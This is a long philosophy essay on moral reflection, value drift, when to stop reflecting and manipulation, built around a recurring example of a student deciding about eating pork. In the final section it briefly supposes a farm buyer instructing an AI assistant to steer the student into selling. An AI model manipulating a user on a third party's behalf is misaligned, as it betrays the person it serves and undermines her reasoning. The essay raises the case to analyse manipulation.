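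Williams imagines a society whose members all use such concepts and never ask whether they should. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. These people apply their concepts carefully and correct their mistakes, so some of their judgments are true, and not by accident. That is knowledge.
2. If they begin to ask whether theirs is a good way to live compared with others, they will probably stop using some of the concepts.
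3. Reflection at that level doesn't give them new ethical knowledge in exchange.
4. So they can end up knowing less than before.

Suppose that in Marta's family it is ungrateful to refuse food that her grandmother has spent all morning cooking, and Marta could always tell an ungrateful refusal from an excusable one. Then she starts to see gratitude at the table as a way to make children eat. She can still predict when her aunts will call someone ungrateful, but she can no longer say it sincerely herself. Moore explains that, on Williams's view, people who lose this kind of knowledge through reflection cannot regain it while they keep reflecting.

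An obvious objection is that there was no knowledge to lose. If villagers call a girl unchaste, and this implies that it is right to shun her, then their judgment was false all along and reflection merely exposed the error. Williams agrees that this follows, or very probably does, if people everywhere are trying to discover the same truth about values. But he says we could instead treat the judgment as part of the villagers' way of life, with no implications about questions they have never raised. He compares it to school slang, where an outsider can't properly call a building "Weeds" but can say that a pupil who does so is speaking the truth.

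The comparison is imperfect because the outsider has another name for the building, whereas, as Williams admits, nothing else picks out exactly what a thick concept does. Moore once argued that nobody can explain how a judgment counts as knowledge without endorsing it. He now thinks a more indirect kind of endorsement is enough, and he gives the doctrine qualified support. A moral realist can still reasonably reject it, but the loss Williams describes is a real risk for someone who thinks that values depend on how people live. Williams doesn't recommend thinking less to avoid that loss, because he expects that people who try to build moral confidence by suppressing argument will usually fail and will sacrifice other goods in the attempt.

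### Why the argument may be right and the intuition wrong

People who distrust long arguments can use the points above as an excuse to keep their comfortable opinions. Peter Singer has criticized that habit for decades. His paper "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005) discusses why most people would divert a trolley to save five people but would not push a man in front of it. Drawing on brain-imaging research by Joshua Greene, Singer suggests that the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotional reaction that evolved when all violence was at close range. The thought of throwing a switch doesn't, because switches are too recent for a similar reaction to have evolved. Singer thinks the reaction should carry no weight, because how long people have been able to kill in a particular way makes no moral difference.

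Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, gives a broader reason to be suspicious of moral intuitions. Natural selection would have favoured people who put their relatives first over any who cared about global justice, and our ancestors did tend to accept nepotism. Cultures also pass on whatever norms suit the parties involved, and these norms vary enormously. But evolution favoured altruism and cooperation too, so Hayward concludes that our starting moral beliefs are a mixture of truth and error, not mostly false. If so, an intuition that conflicts with a good argument could easily be one of the errors.

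People have been wrong before to reject a moral argument because its conclusion seemed absurd. In 1792 the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of women's rights by publishing *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He suggested that if her reasoning worked for women, it would also work for animals, which he expected readers to find ridiculous. Singer tells this story at the start of *Animal Liberation*. Many people now accept that both women and animals have rights.

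This is a strong case for taking strange conclusions seriously, but it doesn't show that we should follow the theory whenever it conflicts with an intuition. Singer's own premises, such as the badness of pain, also have an evolutionary history. He can answer that natural selection would not have favoured equal concern for strangers, so that concern is harder to explain away. Hayward suggests that it may be a by-product of more useful traits, much as a polar bear's weight may be a by-product of its warm coat. That would explain why people have this concern without giving any reason to think it correct.

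Hayward also argues that if moral truths are independent of us in the way some realists think, we have no reason to expect them to be simple or to fit neatly together. A realist of that kind who gives up an intuition because it conflicts with an elegant theory needs a reason other than its elegance to trust the theory. People remember the strange arguments behind the reforms because those arguments turned out well. Edwards's argument was also strange, and nobody has counted how many such arguments were right.

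### Telling a discovery from an overextension

Marta can start by applying Singer's method to the argument as well as to the intuitions it conflicts with. If she dismisses an intuition because of its origin, she should ask whether the same explanation would discredit a premise of the argument. It may discredit the intuition against killing at close range but not the belief that pain is bad, because anyone in pain has direct experience of its badness and isn't relying only on an intuition that helped her ancestors reproduce.

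She can also look closely at what the conclusion would involve. Bennett cites the poet Wilfred Owen, who went to war enthusiastically, saw a man choke to death in a gas attack, and could no longer believe that it was sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Himmler gave orders that the men who carried out executions should "suffer no ill effect in their character and mental attitude". It counts against a conclusion if people can accept it only while shielded from what it means for those affected. But this test would also count against surgery on a frightened child, Huck would have failed it during Jim's imprisonment, and it can't be applied to world Z, which nobody can visit.

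Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, proposes testing moral theories against the testimony of moral exemplars, people of outstanding virtue. He argues that philosophers use intuitions as scientists use data, and that the reliability of data depends on their source. Experiments in many fields suggest that experts have more reliable intuitions than other people. He sees no good reason to think ethics is different, and he identifies moral expertise with virtue, which philosophers have no more of than anyone else. He concludes that philosophers should begin by finding exemplars and asking them what they think.

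The proposal can also revise common opinion. Most people regard heroic self-sacrifice as optional, but heroes often say they had to do it. Arridge takes both views seriously and concludes that the better people are, the more they are morally required to do.

The step from other fields to ethics is the weakest part of the argument. A chess player finds out when a move was bad, but someone who makes a moral mistake may never learn of it. The argument also risks circularity, because people may choose exemplars who fit the moral views they already hold. Huck Finn's neighbours would probably have chosen a kindly slaveholder. Arridge replies that exemplars are easier to identify than some philosophers claim, but one of his own signs that philosophers fall short of virtue is a colleague enjoying a rump steak. Anyone who selects exemplars that way will have excluded most meat-eaters before asking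 about eating meat.

Marta could reduce the problem by choosing people for conduct unrelated to her question, such as rescuing strangers at great risk, and seeing whether they agree. Their experience would bear on what she owes her grandmother, and perhaps on pigs, but it would give them no special insight into a population of 10,500 trillion.

Marta can act on some arguments she can't refute without acting on all of them. Carlsmith treats a strange argument as a clue that there is something to learn, but he wants to feel that he really understands it before changing what he does. By that standard, Marta could give up factory-farmed pork because of Rachels's short argument and what she saw in the film, and read more about wild animals before doing anything that would harm foxes.

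## Value drift

Suppose Marta gives up factory-farmed meat after seeing a film about it, and three years later she eats bacon most weekends. Nobody has argued her out of her view. She shares a flat with two people who fry bacon on Saturdays, she has half forgotten the film, and she no longer cares much about pigs. If a friend traced the change to her flatmates and her fading memory, she would have to admit that neither is a reason to think pigs matter less.

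Value drift is gradual change in a person's values through causes that the person would not accept as reasons for the change. If Marta ate bacon while still thinking it was wrong, she would be weak-willed, like the ethicists who eat meat they condemn, but her values would not have drifted. Her values could also drift without a motive, whereas Dana had $20 to gain from her excuses.

Values can also change gradually without drift. If Marta had visited several farms and found the pigs living well, she would have learned something she could give as her reason for the change. Maturing is harder to tell apart from drift, because getting older is not itself a reason to change one's values. At seven, Marta minded missing a party more than her great-aunt's death, and by twenty she felt the reverse. But in those years she came to understand what death is, and she can give that as her reason. A person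 can also change her values deliberately, for example by volunteering at a hospice in the hope of becoming kinder.

In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, the psychologists Bardi and Goodwin propose a slightly different distinction, between automatic and effortful routes to value change. They list priming, adaptation, identification with others, the wish to be consistent, and direct persuasion as things that help values change. Automatic change is not always drift. Someone who nurses a sick parent may become more patient without trying to, and still be glad to give her parent's needs as the reason for the change.

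### A nobleman, a parent and a jazz lover

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her later. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and if he loses them, he wants her to think of her husband as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

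Parfit asks whether the Russian can release his wife from the promise. Normally, anyone of sound mind can release another person from a promise made to him. An exception is a smoker who asks a friend to withhold his cigarettes and later begs for them, because addiction impairs his judgement. The Russian's judgement is not impaired. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound if she thinks she made her promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists.

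Parfit doesn't explain why the ideals faded, and whether this is drift depends on the cause. Suppose they faded because he spent twenty years socializing with other landowners. The young man would never have accepted that as a reason to change his mind, so he drifted. Now suppose instead that he saw peasants on a neighbouring estate receive land, and most of them lost it to moneylenders within five years. The young man wanted to help peasants, so he would have accepted this as a reason to try something else. In that case he learned, but the document and the promise bind him just as they would if he had drifted.

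A new parent is a less clear case. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and it also changes her core preferences. Becoming a parent is her standard example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. A woman who cares most about her career and her quiet evenings might have a baby and, six months later, be willing to give up both for the baby's sake. Hormones probably helped to change her, but she would give the baby as her reason, not the hormones, and the baby seems a perfectly good reason for loving it. She may also have stopped caring about the famine appeals she used to answer, because she is too tired to read the news. She would hardly call tiredness a reason to care less, so that part of the change is drift.

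Paul's critics think people can know more about parenthood in advance than she allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that some people have looked after a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Richard Pettigrew suggests gathering statistics on how parents' preferences change and giving weight to the preferences one will probably have. Such evidence helps a person predict the change, but not judge whether it would be an insight or a loss.

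The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term aspiration for the effort to acquire a value one does not yet fully grasp. *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts by the researcher Nora Ammann, includes the example of Daniel, who falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that his friend hears something he is missing. He listens attentively for weeks, goes to more concerts, and eventually comes to love jazz. He could not have justified the change in advance, because he couldn't yet say what was good about the music. But he didn't drift, because the music changed him and is also the reason he would give for loving it. If he had come to love jazz because everyone at the club praised his taste, he would have drifted, and he might find it very hard to tell the difference.

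### Why approval at each step is not enough

Suppose Marta goes through twenty long sessions of reflection, and in each one her concern for animals loses 5% of its remaining weight for no reason she would accept. After every session she finds the change since the previous one tolerable. At the start, she would have tolerated losing at most a fifth of her concern.

| Sessions completed | Weight left | Lost in the latest session | Acceptable to Marta at the start? |
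|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% of what remained | yes |
| 4 | 81% | 5% of what remained | yes |
| 5 | 77% | 5% of what remained | no |
| 14 | 49% | 5% of what remained | no |
| 20 | 36% | 5% of what remained | no |

The final figure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Marta approved every step, but her values had changed slightly each time. If she had compared each session with the first instead of the previous one, she would have noticed a problem after the fifth, provided she still cared about the limit she set at the start.

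The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates that difficulty in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he refuses. Then they offer him the same sum for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very peaceful, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He might sensibly plan to stop after five pills, but by then he is only 95% as reluctant as he was originally, and he sees no great harm in going down to 90%. If he keeps reasoning this way, he eventually becomes a murderer.

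Alexander suggests that before taking the first pill, Gandhi swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more. He has to commit in advance because after five pills he would rather set the limit at 90%. Marta's task is harder because she isn't told how much each session changes her values. She could get a rough measure by asking herself the same concrete question after every session, such as how much more she would pay for eggs from hens that live outdoors.

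The same arithmetic applies to changes that most people welcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives love as an example. Nobody is transformed by smiling at a new acquaintance, or by having coffee and then dinner with them, but after decades together two people may have values and plans that neither could have imagined. Or suppose Marta loses, 5% at a time, a contempt for foreigners that she learned as a child. Before the change began, she might have wrongly rejected the result.

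### Tests for acceptable change

The simplest test for value drift is whether the person would have approved of the result beforehand. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a series of Armstrongs, each more altruistic than the last, until their concern extends even to lifeless things. The example is an objection to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system works out people's improved values and acts on them. One reader proposed that the AI should never give a person values he now finds objectionable, but then realized that a committed racist would never accept a version of himself who had lost his racism, even by learning more and thinking with fewer biases.

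Research by Molouki and three colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people regard moral traits and personality as the most central parts of themselves, and that they see a change as more drastic if they don't want it. The Russian's feeling that he would cease to exist without his ideals may therefore show how much he would hate to lose them, whatever the cause. He might feel the same if the evidence from the neighbouring estate changed his mind.

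Approval afterwards is a worse test, because the more thoroughly a process changes the standards people judge it by, the more likely they are to approve of it. Ammann contrasts Daniel with Elsa, who joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Elsa comes to love jazz, and she may be delighted with her new taste and grateful to the people who gave it to her. Likewise, the last Gandhi doesn't object to being a murderer.

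A third test tells the person what caused the change and asks whether she approves of that process, rather than whether she likes the result. This is close to the definition of drift, and it works well for Marta and her flatmates but less well for the Russian. If he is told about the twenty years of dinners, he may reply that the company of sensible people cured him of a young man's resentment and that people always acquire good judgement this way. The last Gandhi could also know about every pill and still approve of taking them.

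Asking the earlier self may not help, because he can be as unreasonable about causes as about results. Imagine a young man whose sect teaches that all doubt comes from the devil. If someone tells him that he will lose his faith by reading historical records about the sect's founder, he will reject that process too, though it is an ordinary case of learning. So when the earlier and later selves disagree about what counts as a reason, the definition of drift doesn't settle whether the change was drift. Someone has to judge whether dinners with landowners teach a man anything about land reform. The answer is easy in this case but won't always be.

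Ammann argues that AI developers must ensure that their systems neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. By her own test, a change is more legitimate the more the person directed it herself and the more able she was to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any point, but the cult made it very hard for Elsa to leave. Ammann puts a third character, Finley, somewhere between them because a recommendation algorithm kept showing Finley videos about jazz. She offers this test as a starting point, not a complete theory.

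One of her readers objected with the example of a hanging bridge that people can cross safely only if they don't stop halfway. Some changes are like this, and a person could have good reason to choose one. Parenthood is an example, since a mother can't return to her old life if she dislikes what she is becoming, yet few people would call her love for the child illegitimate. Marta's bacon is a counterexample in the other direction. Nobody pressured her, and she could have changed course on any Saturday in three years, but she didn't notice that anything was happening.

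The third of the four tests is the most useful for detecting drift, because it directs attention to causes the person can investigate. The ability to stop is better understood as a precaution, because it gives Marta a chance to correct a bad change only after she has found it.

### Long or strange reflection

Reflection can put people in unusual conditions that might cause their values to drift. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor considers what might happen to someone who spends years in an imaginary retreat with a superintelligent adviser. Loneliness and boredom could affect her conclusions. If she is bored, for example, she might be drawn to a startling theory because it is more fun to think about than the view she came with.

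The retreat would also lack ordinary competition. Gloor takes this point from Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, who notes that people discussing values are also competing, for instance by showing that they are intelligent or loyal. Without that pressure, a person might think more carefully and honestly. But Gloor suggests that competition may also be a safeguard, because it discourages people from adopting values that they couldn't motivate themselves to live by. In the retreat, their values could become detached from what normally motivates them and perhaps become more extreme.

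The lack of urgency is a subtler problem. Gloor quotes Nate Soares on the desperation of knowing that you would devote your life to the world's hundredth-biggest problem if there weren't 99 bigger ones. Many people who organise their lives around doing good have felt something similar. In the retreat, however, the outside world is paused, so there are no factory farms to close and nobody to lift out of poverty. Gloor thinks that choosing one's values there might feel more like finally writing a novel than like a mission. A woman who would have devoted her life to farm animals might choose something quite different, even though she hasn't heard any argument that animals matter less.

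The calm choice may not be the distorted one. Desperation can make someone see how bad a situation is, but it can also stop her from thinking about anything else. This is why Gloor counts isolation, competition and urgency among the judgment calls. Everyone reflects in some state of mind, and no state is neutral. Even if Marta knows that her concern for pigs rises when she watches the film and falls when she spends a month in a library, she still has to decide which state lets her see the question more accurately.

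He also counts alienation and addiction as pitfalls. In a case of alienation, a person with an enormous number of options and far more time than anyone is used to could have a breakdown, or commit to some set of values just to get the process over with. In a case of addiction, someone asks the adviser for a simulation to help her compare pleasures with pains, enjoys it, and keeps asking for more. Centuries later, she has forgotten most of the ideals she came to examine. She could have stopped after any simulation, as Gandhi could have stopped after any pill, but her reasons for stopping weakened as she went on.

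This is conjecture, and Gloor offers no data on how likely any of it is. Still, people who go on long silent retreats, spend six years on a doctorate, or talk about ethics mostly with one small group of friends could reasonably ask whether these conditions have affected their values.

### How stable adult values are

Value drift would be a minor concern if adults' values hardly ever changed. Bardi, Lee and colleagues noted in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that researchers assumed adult values were fairly stable but had rarely studied whether they were. They started from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For instance, concern for other people's welfare is opposite the pursuit of power and achievement.

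Four studies followed people over time in several countries and in different circumstances. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to become slightly more important too, and conflicting values slightly less important. This suggests one way drift could happen. If Marta takes a competitive job and comes to care more about success, her concern for others may shrink a little even though she has never reconsidered it. However, the pattern doesn't show whether the participants had good reasons for changing, so it can't show how much of the change was drift.

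Values can drift even when studies report high stability. Psychologists often measure stability by the correlation between people's scores at two times, which mainly shows whether those who cared most about something at first still care most later. If everyone's concern for animals fell to 36% of its original level, the correlation would still be 1. Researchers would also have to compare average scores to detect the fall, and even the averages could stay the same if individuals drifted in opposite directions.

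Bardi and Goodwin say that evidence on value change is scarce. Both papers are more than a decade old, and neither tested what happens to people who reflect on their values for a long time. The experiments on meat come closer to testing this, but they covered only about two months, and Marta took three years to start eating bacon again.

### When guarding against drift prevents learning

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Gloor objected that someone who worries about drift may end up refusing every change she did not expect. The post reminded him of an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Gloor argued that the person at the start of the series has no say in the final result until he has gone through all the arguments himself, and that his own values may already have implications he would find even more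 absurd. Another reader compared Armstrong's worry to that of children who learn that adults care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve "the problem of growing up".

Gloor's objection is strong where there are arguments to work through, but Marta's flatmates never gave her one. If she resists only the changes that happened without reasons, arguments can still change her mind about anything, though she can't always tell which changes those are. Daniel could not have put his reasons into words for some weeks, and the students choosing posters may not have been able to either. If Marta reversed every change she couldn't explain, she would lose some values that are hard to defend in conversation.

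One reader of Armstrong's post suggested, as a compromise, that the AI be allowed to go only two or three steps beyond a person's present values, and that the person be able to raise the limit later if their improved self approved. This would slow drift but not prevent it, because the self who approves the higher limit has already changed, as Gandhi has by the time he considers his sixth pill.

It seems better to investigate an unexplained change. If Marta notices that she cares much less about pigs than she used to, she can watch the film again or visit a farm. If her old concern comes back, she had probably forgotten what the farms are like. If it doesn't, she may have gained a sense of proportion or become callous, and she will need to think about which.

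The young Russian could also have left room for learning by asking his wife to consent only if he gave her a reason that would have persuaded him when they married. Instead, he asked her to refuse whatever he said. This protected the peasants if his dinners changed his values, but it also prevented him from acting on anything he might learn about moneylenders.

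## Stopping too early or never stopping

A moral reflection procedure has to end, and when it ends can determine the result. If Marta had stopped thinking about meat on Monday, she would have gone on eating pork. She stopped on Friday and gave it up, and three years later she was eating bacon again. Anyone who wants to act on her reflective view has to choose one of these dates. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they use AI systems, judges events by the preferences a person has at one fixed time, but mentions alternatives such as asking over a longer period. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on people whose moral answers shift over time, argues that the choice depends on why the answers changed.

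### Conservative and open-minded strategies

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor defines a conviction as an opinion that a person protects against change. Reflection can no longer help someone at the conservative extreme, because she has a conviction about everything. Someone at the open-minded extreme has no convictions and keeps learning, but if she wants an answer, her strategy has to become more conservative as she nears the end of her reflection.

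The case against extreme conservatism is mostly historical. Intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them, and it would be surprising if people today had nothing left to learn. New science may also show that a debate rests on confused categories. Marta had never examined her views about animals before her course, so she would have been foolish to commit herself on Monday.

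Gloor has two arguments against extreme open-mindedness. First, Marta has to make judgment calls before she can reflect, such as what to read first. If she is competent to make those, he asks, why can't she also settle some moral questions early? Second, she has far more experience of ordinary moral questions than of designing long programmes of reflection, which might lead her astray.

The second argument is stronger. Marta can replace a bad reading list halfway through the week, but she will defend a conviction, so she can be fit to choose the list without being fit to form the conviction. However, if she is sure that cruelty is wrong, she may reasonably trust that conviction more than an untried procedure that could lead her to abandon it.

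### Committing too early

A commitment is premature if the person stops reflecting for a reason that has nothing to do with how well she understands the question. Marta might settle the matter on Friday because she is tired and has an essay due. The film might upset her so much that she accepts whichever answer ends the distress soonest, even that pigs feel very little. Or she might have told her friends that she is a vegetarian now, so reading a good defence of meat-eating would feel like a betrayal. Gloor suspects that people differ in how early they commit partly because some have built their self-image around a view and some have a stronger need for closure.

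A premature conclusion can still be true. Marta can check whether she is stopping too early by asking whether she would also have stopped if the evidence so far had pointed the other way. Suppose she reads up to nine articles, each equally likely to push her towards or away from eating meat by the same amount, and stops as soon as the articles she has read favour eating meat overall. She will end up in favour of eating meat about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if she always read all nine.

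People also commit early because of mistaken theories. Gloor mentions the beliefs that people can't be wrong about their own values unless there is an objective moral truth, and that a rational person must have a precise value for everything. He thinks people can reasonably commit early if they understand the rival positions well enough to pass for a supporter of each, or if a conviction feels too important to expose to drift. But a fanatic could also give the second reason, so it is safe only for convictions that have already survived some criticism.

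### Deferring without end

Marta could instead leave the question to her future self. She will know more about animal minds each year, so each postponement seems sensible, but she could keep postponing and never decide. Meanwhile she still has to eat, so every day she acts on one answer or the other.

Gloor thinks some people defer because they are waiting for a feeling of certainty that may never come. More time and information don't change what it is like to choose one's values, and people may still worry that they are reasoning in the wrong way. Someone who has never practised forming her own views may also take her lack of them as proof that she isn't ready.

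A commenter objected that he was too confused about consciousness and other things to form moral convictions safely, and he hoped future technology would help him think better. He also didn't see how he could keep a conviction after hearing a persuasive argument against it, unless he refused to listen. Gloor replied that a conviction is only a confident expectation of not changing one's mind, and that people occasionally turn out to be wrong about this. He agreed that questions about consciousness can wait, but said that people have to decide now how much of their lives to devote to others. He doubted that future technology would make that decision much easier.

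Marta's question is partly of each kind. It depends on what pigs feel, which scientists may understand better in twenty years, but she has to answer it at lunchtime.

### Carlsmith's three problems

Deferring makes most sense if Marta's idealized values are already a fact about her that she can discover. Joe Carlsmith was once inclined to accept a view of this kind, but he now sees three problems with letting idealized values determine what someone should value.

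The problem of **circularity** arises because someone has to choose the idealization. Suppose an altruist learns that a novel turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods, and he wonders whether his idealized self should have read it. If he decides by his present attitudes, they may conflict, and he cannot be mistaken about which procedure to trust. If he decides by his idealized attitudes, he first needs to know which idealization to use, which is what he was trying to decide. His approving of the procedure afterwards is not enough either, since Elsa might also approve of her jazz cult. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about designing AI systems. Preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, so people disagree about those too.

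Any stopping point for the reflection also looks arbitrary. Suppose Marta's idealized values are whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years. A hundred copies with a million years might catch a mistake that the ten had missed, and a second team could check the hundred copies' work.

The problem of **indeterminacy** is that equally good idealizations may produce different values, for instance because they present experiences in different orders. Full information may not help. If Marta can't work out from the facts she has now how to weigh her grandmother's feelings against a pig's life, it isn't obvious that she could with more facts.

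The problem of **passivity** arises if the idealization succeeds. Suppose Marta should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then she becomes fully informed. The theory now tells her to do whatever she would do, so she has no one else to consult and has to choose. Carlsmith grants that a theory based on desires could avoid this loop, because desires arise without a decision.

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. They can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers, but they decide how much to listen. One friend was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self and the procedure that produced it.

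It would still be a mistake for Marta to spend her life eating bricks if none of her plausible idealized selves would want to. But Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how a choice that creates a value can be more than arbitrary. Gloor takes a middle position, in which people discover a good deal by reflecting but still have to commit themselves at some point.

### Realism and convergence

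A moral realist will reject Carlsmith's conclusion. If the suffering of pigs matters whatever anyone thinks, Marta can't make it unimportant by choosing to, and Ivor can't make random killing right by committing himself to it. Carlsmith accepts that, on the view he is discussing, a perfectly coherent person who wants to maximise suffering need not be making a mistake by his own standards. For many people, this will be reason enough to be realists. His three problems don't count against realism, because they are problems for people who want to replace it with idealized values.

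Even so, realism doesn't tell Marta when to stop reflecting. On Gloor's account, a realist should form a conviction once she knows enough to see the correct answer, but the man who ate the delicious candy also thought he could see it. *The Specification Trap* points out, in discussing AI, that realism turns the problem into one of estimation without supplying a method. Marta has to take her last step without a guarantee, whether it is a best guess, as a realist would say, or partly a choice, as Carlsmith would.

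Someone who expects reflection to converge has a better answer to the first two problems. If every sensible procedure leads to the same values, it hardly matters which one Marta uses or how many copies of her take part. Nobody knows whether reflection converges in this way. In Freivogel's simulations, reasoners with different starting points usually reached different views, though they never talked to one another.

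The possibility that procedures converge is a reason to defer for people who have no firm view yet, but not for people who do. The argument for deferring is that if procedures converge, Marta loses by keeping her present view, and if they don't, one outcome is as good as another, so she loses nothing by deferring. Gloor rejects the second claim by comparing moral ideals to athletic ones. A marathon runner can know that sprinters are just as fit in a different way and still care about running marathons, so she has something to lose if a procedure might turn her into a sprinter.

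Carlsmith would let Marta reject her idealized values even if every procedure agreed on them, which is harder to accept. If every careful version of her reached the same view, they probably all met some consideration she hasn't heard yet. Unless she has reason to suspect that something corrupted all of them, it would be stubborn to reject the view before finding out what persuaded them.

### Under-defined values

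Suppose Marta rejects factory farming in every careful run of reflection. In half the runs, she also decides it is wrong to kill a pig painlessly after a good life, and in the other half she decides it isn't. Her values are then well defined about factory farming but under-defined about painless killing, because no fact about her determines which view is hers.

This makes no difference in a canteen that serves only factory-farmed pork, but it does in a farm shop. More thinking won't help her there, because there is no answer to find. She can choose a side, compromise by buying the pork only for Sunday lunch, or decide that she doesn't mind either way.

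Gloor sees nothing wrong with knowingly having under-defined values. He thinks they are a problem only for someone who would have reflected differently if she had known her values were under-defined. For example, Marta might have avoided taking a side because she assumed experts would eventually find the correct answer. If she learned there might not be one, she might start trusting her own judgement more.

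Under-defined values and unfinished thinking feel much the same to the person reflecting. One clue is whether Marta is still learning anything. If she can explain the best arguments on both sides and has gone back to the question several times, but her answer keeps changing with her mood, more reading probably won't settle it.

### Weighing reflection against delay

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats further reflection like a weather forecast that someone might pay for. The value of either is the expected value of the decision the person would make with it, minus the expected value of the decision they would make without it.

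Suppose Marta has inherited the family pig farm, and a buyer has made an offer that nobody else is likely to match. She is 60% confident that selling is right. A wrong decision either way would lose her 100 units of whatever she cares about, and each month of delay would lose her 5. After a month of reflection she would choose correctly 80% of the time, and after a second month, 83%.

| When she decides | Chance of a mistake | Expected loss from mistakes | Cost of delay | Total |
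|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| After one month | 20% | 20 | 5 | **25** |
| After two months | 17% | 17 | 10 | 27 |

She should decide after one month of reflection, even though she would be slightly more likely to get it right after two. If she were going to sell no matter what she concluded, reflection would not help her make this decision.

The value of reflection depends heavily on how reliable it is. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a foundation head with $10 million to give either to a malaria charity or to campaigns for cage-free hens. She is 99% sure that helping hens has no value, but if it does, the hen campaigns would do 38 times as much good as the malaria charity. If the majority opinion of philosophers is right 90% of the time, finding out what they think is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75% reliability it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth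 nothing, because she would fund the malaria charity whatever they said.

These numbers are made up, and nobody knows how reliable moral reflection is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study has changed one's mind, and how much difference that made. They acknowledge that frequent changes could instead reflect overconfidence. Their formula also assumes a perfectly rational person, who would never give a bad argument too much weight, whereas Marta might. If a month of motivated reading would leave her right only 55% of the time, she should decide about the farm now.

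London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under broad conditions, a person can expect to gain by pausing to refine her values. Suppose Marta values Sunday lunch at 10. On reflection, she finds that lunch with the pork and lunch without it differ in value to her, one being worth 14 and the other 6. The average is still 10, but now she can choose the better version. The proof assumes that she doesn't expect reflection to change her valuation of an option on average. It also covers only people who are working out commitments they already have, not people whose experiences transform them, and it doesn't account for the time reflection takes. It is therefore a good argument for pausing to reflect, but not for doing so indefinitely.

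Marta can stop sooner when a decision is easy to reverse. Suppose she is 60% confident that she should give up pork, and each month on the wrong diet counts as a loss of 5. If she eats pork while she thinks for a month, her expected loss is 60% of 5, or 3. If she gives it up while she thinks, it is 40% of 5, or 2. She benefits from the month's reflection either way, so she might as well start with the diet that seems more likely to be right.

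Decisions can be less reversible than they look. After a month without pork, Marta may have begun to notice only what supports her choice, and she may be embarrassed to tell her friends if she changes her mind. It would help to set a date to reconsider and write down in advance what would persuade her to eat pork again.

She may also be able to make the larger decision more reversible. Suppose the buyer would agree to rent the farm for a year, and she would lose only 10 if the lease turned out to be a mistake. Her expected loss from signing today is 40% of 10, or 4, which is less than the 5 she would lose by waiting a month. She can sign the lease now and use the year to decide whether to sell.

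## Manipulation

The buyer who wants Marta's farm would gain if she concluded that selling is right. Suppose he offers her an AI assistant to talk the decision over with, but has instructed it to get her to sell. She might still reach the right conclusion, but she would have a new reason to doubt it.

Manipulation influences a person by exploiting her weaknesses. Rational persuasion instead gives her better grounds, for instance by telling her something true and relevant that she didn't know. Coercion changes her options, as when someone threatens to burn down her barn. Most real attempts to persuade mix good grounds with appeals to weakness, so it is often hard to tell which kind of influence someone is using.

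### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several attempts to define manipulation more precisely. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as **hidden influence**, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers a salesman who pretends to be a friend, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice.

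Robert Noggle's early account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much interest in something that hardly matters. Nagging is also a problem for this account, since a person can give in to it without believing anything false.

Moti Gorin suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Roughly, the manipulator would push someone the same way whether or not there was good reason to go that way. This definition is ambiguous because "reasons" could mean what serves the person's interests, what is morally right, or what makes sense given her own beliefs.

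Suppose an activist tells Marta a true story about a barn fire that killed two thousand pigs, and Marta is too frightened to sleep. The influence isn't hidden if she knows what the activist wants and why she is afraid. It is trickery if such fires are very rare and the activist is trying to make her think about little else, but not if they are common and Marta had been complacent. On Gorin's account, it matters whether the activist would have told the story just as vividly if such fires almost never happened. So a story isn't manipulative merely because it is frightening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new.

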